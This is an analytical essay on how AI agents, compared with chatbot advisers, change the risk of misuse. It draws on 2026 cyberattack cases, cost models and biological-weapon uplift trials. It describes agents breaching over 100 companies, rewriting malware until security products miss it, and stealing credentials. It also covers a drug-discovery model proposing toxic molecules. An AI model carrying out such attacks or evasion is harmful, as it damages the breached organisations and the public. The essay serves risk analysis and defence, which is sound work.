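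The Reuters journalist Raphael Satter examined the records independently and identified the victims. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) reports that the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites since 25 September and had succeeded at more than 100 companies by mid-October. The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker had described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

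A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for other systems connected with the company, found one with a subtle flaw, and got in after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Satter he had assumed such agents would need at least some supervision.

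He estimated that the AI had cost about $5,000, or $50 for each company breached. Roughly one in twelve attempts succeeded, so each attempt cost about $4. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety organisation, cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent's attempt to hack a website cost about $10, an eighth of the cost of a human expert. At roughly $80 an attempt, 1,200 attempts by experts would have cost $96,000. This probably understates the saving, since Fang and colleagues used test sites and an expert would need longer on most real ones.

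Nobody has published how many hours the hacker spent. But 100 break-ins of 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours, and the campaign had lasted about 500 hours. For the successful attacks alone, an average of four or five must have been running at once, day and night. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the average was about 55 at once. A single person with a chatbot could not have worked at that rate.

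The losses are much less clear than the number of break-ins. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken. Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. The $50 is therefore the price of getting in, and the damage might be very small at most of the companies and serious at a few. But Fagerland saw another Cairn user steal a large number of credit card records, and a third user set agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

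### Other attacks in 2026

A beginner can now do what used to require a skilled team. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes an attacker who got into 14 organisations and stole sensitive data. Security researchers at OALABS recovered the attacker's whole working directory, which showed that agents had studied the targets, written the attack code and collected the data. It also revealed the attacker's identity and location in Addis Ababa, so the agents evidently hadn't supplied an experienced criminal's caution along with the technical skill.

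| Attack | Organisations targeted | Organisations breached | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | About 30 | A handful | Chose targets and approved major steps |
| Beginner using Claude Code and Codex | Not known | 14 | Wrote vague prompts |
| Card thefts that Gambit Security reported in September 2026 | Not known | 25 | Not known |
| Attacks on online shops from September 2026 | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | Wrote brief instructions and automated the choice of targets |

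The number of victims rises steeply, but the targets were not equally hard. The spies wanted particular ministries and companies, while the hacker who attacked online shops could move on if one proved difficult. The later cases also came to light partly because the attackers were careless, so more careful attackers are missing from the table.

Governments and criminals use agents in similar ways. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a campaign whose targets included the archives of a Taiwanese political party. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers a system with 44 agents, though the number of agents is a poor measure of the damage they did.

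Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed accounts, covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what most misuse looks like.

One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, had agents check whether security products were detecting its malicious software. If so, the agents rewrote and retested it until it escaped detection. People intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. A chatbot could have suggested changes, but a person would have had to notice the problem, make the changes and test them every time. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, but this group had automated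 the work of changing them.

Another operator, probably connected with the criminal collective ShinyHunters, used agents for nearly all of the work. The operator broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The operator then collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

### Attention, money and skill

The simplest explanation for these numbers is that delegation frees the attacker from having to attend to each attack. Three things limit the number of attempts: the attacker's time, the money for AI, and the supply of targets. If $A$ is the hours available and each attempt needs $a$ of them, $M$ is the budget and each attempt costs $c$, there are $N$ targets, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

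$$\text{expected break-ins} = p \times \min\left(\frac{A}{a},\ \frac{M}{c},\ N\right)$$

Suppose an attacker has 200 hours, $5,000 and a list of 2,000 targets (the figures in this example are partly invented). With an adviser, each attempt takes 20 hours, costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time. The attacker has time for ten attempts and can expect two break-ins. With an agent, each attempt takes six minutes of the attacker's time, costs $4 and succeeds only 8% of the time. The attacker now has time to attack every target but only enough money for 1,250 of them, and can expect 100 break-ins, fifty times as many as with the adviser, despite the lower success rate.

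Help with a single step is worth much less. CeSIA cites figures for phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. Emails written by AI succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 60% for those written by people, and took 40% less time to create. Someone limited only by writing time could therefore expect about 1.8 times as many successes an hour. That is useful to a criminal, who still has to use each stolen password.

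Once an attacker's attention is no longer scarce, money may become the limit, but criminals can get round that too by making someone else pay for the agents. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that an attacker had stolen a victim's access key for AI services and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. OpenAI unwittingly paid for the attack on Hugging Face in much the same way.

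Delegation also replaces skill, an effect the formula only partly captures. The beginner in Addis Ababa could leave most of the technical work to agents. With an adviser, the same person would have had to understand and apply the answers, and $p$ might have been close to zero.

By contrast, a government with hundreds of trained hackers may save time by using an agent without being able to do anything it couldn't already do. CeSIA notes American claims that Chinese state hackers have already positioned themselves inside critical infrastructure in the United States. If so, restraint is what prevents a devastating attack there, and giving the hackers agents would add little to the maximum damage they could do.

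Agents could increase the maximum damage that weaker groups can do, because attacks on software can cause great physical and economic harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made airlines stop flights and hospitals cancel operations, and caused over $5 billion of damage. That was an accident, and nobody has shown that an agent could cause anything like it on purpose. The 2026 cases are mostly evidence of many small or medium-sized attacks, so they are much better evidence about expected damage than about the worst case.

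An attacker probably gains least from delegating to an agent when success is hard to check. Agents attacking a shop can easily test whether they control it, so a false report is soon exposed, but an agent searching a ministry's files for valuable secrets has no such test. That may be one reason people in the espionage cases kept reviewing what the agents found, while the shop attacker could leave the agents alone.

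### The missing comparison for cyberattacks

The cases above involve different people, targets and models, so they can't separate the effect of delegation from that of rapid improvement in the models. An ideal experiment would randomly give similar attackers either a chatbot or an agent that used the same model, have them attack a sealed test network, and count the break-ins. No such experiment seems to exist.

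The closest substitute is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and found no statistically significant difference in scores between people who used only the chat window, people who reached the model through their own programs, and people who used an agentic programming tool.

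The type of product an attacker used is a poor guide to whether they delegated the attack, so this finding doesn't show that agents add nothing. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, yet most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the attackers used AI to develop malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. A person can use a programming agent to write a virus and then do everything else by hand. Someone can also copy commands from a chat window into a computer one after another, which is slow but not so different from an agent loop.

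The kind of help attackers asked for mattered more. The 54 attackers who had AI help them move through a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 attackers. The Chinese espionage group scored 100, the maximum, although it used a similar range of techniques to many medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to how it connected the techniques and let Claude carry them out.

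This is weak evidence that delegation makes attackers more dangerous. The score combines how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed and how much harm was done or possible. An attacker who lets the model do more will therefore tend to score higher, even if the victims lose no more as a result. Guru and colleagues also point out that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

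The share of accounts that posed at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More of their users were using AI inside networks they had already entered, though they were not necessarily more skilled. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

### Forty thousand molecules

An agent can complete an attack on a computer because computers accept typed commands. It can't grow a virus or mix a chemical without a person or a machine to do the physical work. So in biology and chemistry, more of the added danger comes from advice and design, which don't require agency.

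A much-cited demonstration from 2022 involved no agent. Urbina and colleagues took an AI model that helps to discover medicines and had it look for poisons instead. According to CeSIA, it proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make the molecules.

Turning a list of molecules into a weapon takes much more work. The predictions may be wrong, and some of the molecules may be impossible to make or may break down before anyone can use them. An attacker would need a production method, ingredients that governments often control, suitable equipment, and enough skill to avoid poisoning themselves. The poison would then have to reach other people in a sufficient dose. Attackers also already have deadly molecules to choose from, since chemists have known of several for decades, and finding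 one was not what held Aum Shinrikyo back.

The demonstration supports one part of Nielsen's argument about "recipes for ruin". A system built to find useful things found harmful ones very quickly, with no goal beyond the one its users set. An agent running the same search would have produced the same list.

### Trials of biological advice

Early evidence on advice was rather alarming. In a 2023 classroom exercise described by CeSIA, students with no background in biology used chatbots for an hour to gather information about possible pandemic pathogens and how people might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it didn't show whether the students could have done as well with a search engine. It also didn't show whether they could have used the information.

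RAND published a controlled experiment in January 2024 in which small teams playing attackers spent several weeks planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology likewise concluded in 2024 that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing sources of information. Both findings concern models that are now several generations old.

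Newer models help more with planning. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it asked people without specialist training to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had the model without its safeguards averaged 63%. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, but the gap was large enough that Anthropic added stricter protections when it released the model.

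A good plan may not help much in the laboratory. In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial's results on individual tasks are somewhat less reassuring. The group with AI did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was clearly more than chance. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end would mean that AI made success less likely. If the central figure were right and applied to each of five steps in a plan, the chance of completing all five would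 rise more than fivefold. So few people completed the sequence in either group that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and it didn't test models released since then.

It also tested novices. CeSIA cites an estimate by Kevin Esvelt that about 30,000 people worldwide had the skills in 2022 to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus. AI advice might help these people more than novices, because they could act on it, or less, because they already know most of it.

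According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and that its latest models restrict such research more strictly. The blocked attempts are evidence that people are trying to get this kind of help, but they don't show how far anyone would have got.

### Where an agent would add less

None of these trials compared an agent with a chatbot, and no published study seems to have compared the two on the same biological task. Any estimate of the difference therefore has to be based on reasoning about which parts of the work an agent could take over.

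An agent could do a great deal at a desk. It could search the scientific literature, run design software, compare suppliers and keep track of a project for months. An adviser already helps with most of this, although the person has to do more of the reading. Suppose that desk work and laboratory work must both succeed, and that their chances are independent. With invented figures:

| Help the attacker has | Desk work succeeds | Laboratory work succeeds | Both succeed |
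|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| An adviser | 90% | 7% | 6.3% |
| An agent that does the desk work | 95% | 7% | 6.7% |
| An agent with an automated laboratory | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |

In this example, the adviser more than doubles the chance of success. Replacing it with an agent adds less than half a percentage point, because the agent improves only the desk work and the laboratory work still fails 93% of the time.

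The agent would have a larger advantage over an adviser if its user were lazy, impatient or unable to organise a long project. Some attacks, such as one on a shop's website, need no helpers. For attacks that involve physical work, the agent might also recruit people to do it, but hiring them would create witnesses, as it would for a rogue agent.

The number of attempts matters less here too. The shop attacker could fail more than a thousand times and lose only $4 each time. A failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and days of work, and may attract attention or injure someone. But one success with a contagious disease could do more damage than any number of break-ins at shops. A small increase in the probability of that success could therefore outweigh a large increase in the number of cyberattacks, so the adviser's part of the danger could still be large even though the agent's is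 small.

### Machines that can do the physical work

How much an attacker gains from an agent depends less on whether the attack is digital or physical than on whether the agent can control the targets and equipment without a person. Military drones, for example, are physical but accept commands from software. CeSIA mentions reports to the UN Security Council that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. It also notes that a person can normally control only one drone, may refuse an unlawful order, and loses contact if the enemy jams the signal. Autonomy removes all three limits, so a commander with a swarm of armed autonomous drones gains from delegation in the same way as the hacker with 1,200 targets.

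Laboratory work may be changing in the same way. Some companies run "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. Benchtop machines can make DNA to order. Both reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill, which was the main obstacle in the Active Site trial.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an example in which GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, an automated laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of making a harmless test protein by 40%. An agent loop like this, with robots as its tools, can learn from thousands of failures without a person working at the bench, which an adviser could not do.

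The experiments consisted of mixing liquids in many different proportions, which robots do well, and people still had to supply the machines. Growing living cells, noticing contamination and repairing equipment are harder to automate, so the results don't prove that agents can now do laboratory work in general. Nobody has published a trial in which novices attempted the same biological tasks with and without an automated laboratory.

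A cloud laboratory is also a business with staff, records and a reason to avoid helping attackers. It can check who its customers are and refuse suspicious work, which gives defenders an opportunity to intervene that they don't have when an agent attacks a website directly. This protection depends on how carefully laboratories screen. Companies that sell DNA have a poor record of screening, as the test with the 1918 influenza sequence showed. A government with its own automated laboratory would face no such check, but it would already have scientists, so it would gain less from an agent.

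If careless laboratories became common, they would also help attackers who have only an adviser. Someone could ask a chatbot what instructions to send the laboratory, send them, and paste the results back into the chat. The agent's advantage would be that it could repeat this hundreds of times without getting tired, which would help most in projects that need a lot of trial and error.
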